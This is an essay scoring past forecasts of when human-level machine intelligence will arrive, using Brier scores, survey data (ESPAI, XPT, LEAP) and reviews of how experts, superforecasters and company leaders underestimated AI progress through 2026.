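Several of the 10% years have passed. Carrier's was 2020, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2022, and Kruel's interviewees gave 2025. The 2023 ESPAI respondents gave 2027 and the Oxford conference attendees gave 2028, both still to come. People disagree about whether HLMI already exists, so we first assume that it still won't exist at the end of 2026.

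Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. With no HLMI by the end of 2020, Carrier's 10% scores 0.10² = 0.01. Had it arrived, he would have scored 0.90² = 0.81. Nobody can expect to gain by shading an answer under this rule, because someone who really believes the chance is q expects a score of

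q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

and this is lowest when p = q.

### What a missed 10% year is worth

Carrier gave a 90% chance that HLMI would not arrive by 2020, while a rival who thought it impossible would have given 100%. A reader who found the two equally credible in 2011 should have favoured the rival by only 53 to 47 at the end of 2020. If HLMI has still not arrived by the end of 2040, the year by which Carrier gave it a 50% chance, the odds become 2 to 1. They reach 10 to 1 only if it has not arrived by the end of 2080.

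Adding more forecasters hardly helps us score the answers. Of the 168 people who gave Müller and Bostrom a 10% year, at least 84 named 2022 or earlier. They were all forecasting the same machine, so if their 10% was right, there was a 90% chance that all 84 would see the year pass without it. If each had been forecasting a different invention, the chance that none of the 84 would appear in time would have been at most 0.9⁸⁴, or about one in 7,000, and we could have concluded that the group was far too hopeful.

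A conditional forecast also counts only if its condition held. Carrier's answer still counts under the condition in Kruel's question, but nobody can score it if Kruel's remark about wars and disasters is taken literally.

### Carrier's curve at the end of 2026

The gamma curve fitted to Carrier's three years gives a 22% chance of HLMI by the end of 2026. If it hasn't come by then, that 22% is gone and the remaining 78% has to be scaled up to 100%. The new median is the point at which half of the remainder has been used up, which on the original curve is

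(1 + 0.22) / 2 = 61%.

The curve reaches 61% about 35.5 years after 2011, so the median moves from 2040 to about 2046. The 10% and 90% years become roughly 2030 and 2083. A straight line between Carrier's own points rises more slowly after 2040 and gives a new median of 2051.

This can happen without Carrier changing his mind, because his original estimate gave some chance to years that have since passed without HLMI. On the gamma curve, the median moves 6.5 years later while 15 years pass, so the remaining wait shrinks from 29 years to about 20. If HLMI instead depends on one missing idea that is equally likely to turn up in any year, the wait never shrinks. Someone who believed that in 2011, with a median of 2040, should now give a median of 2055.

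A predicted date that moves later is therefore poor evidence of bad forecasting. A date that barely moves can be more interesting. In ESPAI, the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. A group that had learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived in those six years would have moved its date later.

The update to 2046 is based only on HLMI not having arrived. In 2026, Carrier would also know how much AI has improved since 2011, which might well move his date earlier again.

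### If the milestone is judged met

A judge with a lenient definition could decide that HLMI arrived in 2026. For each forecast, the table gives the implied chance of arrival by the end of 2026, interpolated linearly between the published years, and the Brier scores it would get if HLMI were judged to have arrived by then and if it were not.

| Forecast | Chance by end of 2026 | Score if absent | Score if met |
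|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 22% | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Müller and Bostrom's medians | 19% | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Kruel's medians | 14% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Oxford medians | 9% | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The ranking of the four real forecasts reverses depending on whether the milestone is judged to have been met, so which forecast looks best depends on how the milestone is defined. The differences between their scores are also much larger if it has been met.

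An arrival in 2026 would not discredit Carrier's estimates, despite the 0.61. It would fall between his 10% and 50% years, a period to which he gave 40% of his probability. It would also settle his 2040 and 2080 dates in his favour. The AGI-09 attendees may already be in this position on an easier milestone, passing a Turing test. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, they gave AI a 10% chance of doing so by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, if short conversations count.

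A clearer example from the 2022 tournament, XPT, will resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the result will barely separate the two groups, since the superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%.

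### Ninety-five older forecasts

Some people named a single year for AI, and a few of those years are long past. Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 dated forecasts and found that 15 had failed and 34 had put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Their split between experts and non-experts came from a misread column, but the count of 34 doesn't depend on it. When Armstrong recounted the cleaned-up data for Grace, 36% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, and 22% fell more than 75 years ahead.

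One cynical explanation is that a date 20 years away is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off for anybody to refute during the predictor's current career. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster of predictions around 20 years weak evidence that experts prefer this range. The cluster could also come from honest predictions, since people who think a single unpredictable idea is missing will give about the same wait whenever someone asks.

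Armstrong and Sotala were struck that the failed forecasts had the same distribution of predicted waiting times as the rest, and suspected that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that they compared failed forecasts with all forecasts, not old ones with new ones. The failures are also a biased sample of the old forecasts, because they exclude any whose date hasn't arrived, such as a 1965 forecast that AI would come in 2065.

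The evidence is weaker for a second cynical theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people expect exciting technology to arrive towards the end of their own lives, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 put AI within five years either side of the expected death. Chance alone would produce about that many if the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over fifty years. The theory also implies that older people should predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (r = −0.017).

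### Feedback, and where to get it

To explain why experts might do badly at this, Armstrong and Sotala used a list of conditions under which expert judgment tends to be reliable. The list comes from the psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 work and later research by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. The table applies six of the conditions to two kinds of forecast.

| Condition for good judgment | A test score one year ahead | The date of HLMI |
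|---|---|---|
| The task repeats | Yes | No |
| Feedback arrives | Within a year | Not for decades, if ever |
| Experts agree on what they are judging | Mostly | No |
| Objective analysis is possible | Yes, from published scores | Very little |
| The problem breaks into parts | Partly | Partly |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |

Feedback matters most to good forecasting, and forecasters of HLMI get almost none. The obvious remedy is to also ask the same people about nearer events. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that many of their milestones were predicted to occur within a decade, and that the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were.

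Sandberg and Bostrom had already tried this on a small scale when they asked whether Watson would win at *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, with a range of 30% to 90%. One person thought Watson had already won, having confused a training match with the real one. Because Watson won, the median gets a Brier score of 0.13. The philosophers' 50% scores 0.25, the same as a coin toss, and the 70% from general academics and business people scores 0.09.

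All 35 people were forecasting the same match, so the result is only weak evidence that the last group forecasts better. It favours a 70% forecaster over a 50% one by only 7 to 5. Even if events that the academics rate at 70% do happen 70% of the time, it would take about 36 separate questions, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in their favour.

### ESPAI's tasks after six and a half years

The 2016 ESPAI had 32 tasks, which is nearly enough to score. Levermore (2023), writing for AI Impacts, checked which ones AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine by then, and he judged that ten had been achieved, including writing simple Python code and winning the World Series of Poker. The researchers' overall sense of pace was good. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times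 as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 would happen, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. Levermore used a more lenient baseline, shuffling the researchers' forecasts among the tasks at random, which scored 0.31. But shuffling puts confident forecasts on the wrong tasks, which scores worse than giving every task the same chance. His rounding was also slightly unfair to the researchers, since he counted a task as 10% likely even when the year they gave it a 50% chance of happening by was only months away.

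According to Levermore, AI had moved faster than expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. In 2016 the researchers gave even odds that a machine would be able to fold laundry as well as a person within 5.5 years, and to produce and prove theorems fit for top journals within fifty. Levermore judged that in 2023 AI still could not fold laundry that well. The biggest surprise came in 2026, when AI was proving famous conjectures.

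### Two tests of superforecasters

The XPT allows a comparison between kinds of forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Of the four about AI, three asked about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

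| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time. Each question alone favours the experts by a factor of two to four. If the questions were independent, the combined factor would be about 65 to 1. But all four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so the real figure is much lower, perhaps nearer to the factor for a single question.

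The climate questions suggest another reason for caution, because on those the experts were too optimistic, and again more so than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may expect more of technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

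LEAP ran a similar test in the spring of 2026. Panelists forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert takes. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that this almost matched the experts' year-end forecast with more than seven months left. The same experts gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks by 2030, which implies that the record would take two or three years to double after 2026.

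### Who expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many such forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded in October that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Most of what those leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

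Todd is a LEAP panelist and had thought himself bullish. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd says he made his early mistakes because progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

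He also reports a result from the December 2024 round of ESPAI, so at least part of that round is now public. The median of more than 1,000 respondents expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, 28 years before that date. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of those problems, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

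Not all the forecasts erred in the same direction. Most forecasters expected that AI would not have had a large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed *AI 2027*, their own scenario in which AI automates coding and then far surpasses people during 2027. They estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July. But the scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

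People who follow AI closely also did better than Todd's headline suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on one coding test and too low on tests of cybersecurity and computer use. Their worst miss was on the combined revenue of three AI companies. They forecast $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

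Several of these scorers were judging their own work, so their scores call for some care. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess Ray Kurzweil's old predictions, the predictions were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

### From next year's scores to dates decades away

Correcting the distant dates by the size of past misses gives very different results depending on which forecasts the correction is based on. Todd expected FrontierMath to take about five years to reach the level it reached in one. Cutting the LEAP experts' remaining wait by the same factor would move their date from 2050 to about 2031. But the 2016 ESPAI researchers had the overall pace about right, so a correction based on their forecasts would leave 2050 almost unchanged.

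The results so far give little support to either correction. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with people's views of long-term risks. A reader can't yet use recent scores to identify the best distant forecasts.

Part of the reason is that people can agree about the next test result but disagree about what it means. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who argues that HLMI is still several decades away. Erdil can accept rapid gains on benchmarks because he doubts that they measure progress towards HLMI, so a surprising score should move Lifland's date much more than his.

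How much the recent misses matter also depends on the definition, since they mostly concern mathematics and software. They are better evidence that LEAP's 2050, which leaves out physical work, is too late than that ESPAI's 2047 is. ESPAI's date is for "every task", so being wrong by decades about mathematics hardly affects it if robots still can't wire a house.

Surveyors could avoid some of this guesswork by asking in advance which nearer events would change a respondent's date. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents to name any milestone that would make them expect HLMI within five years. One respondent's list included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. If AI reached that level in 2026, that respondent's forecast can be scored in 2031.
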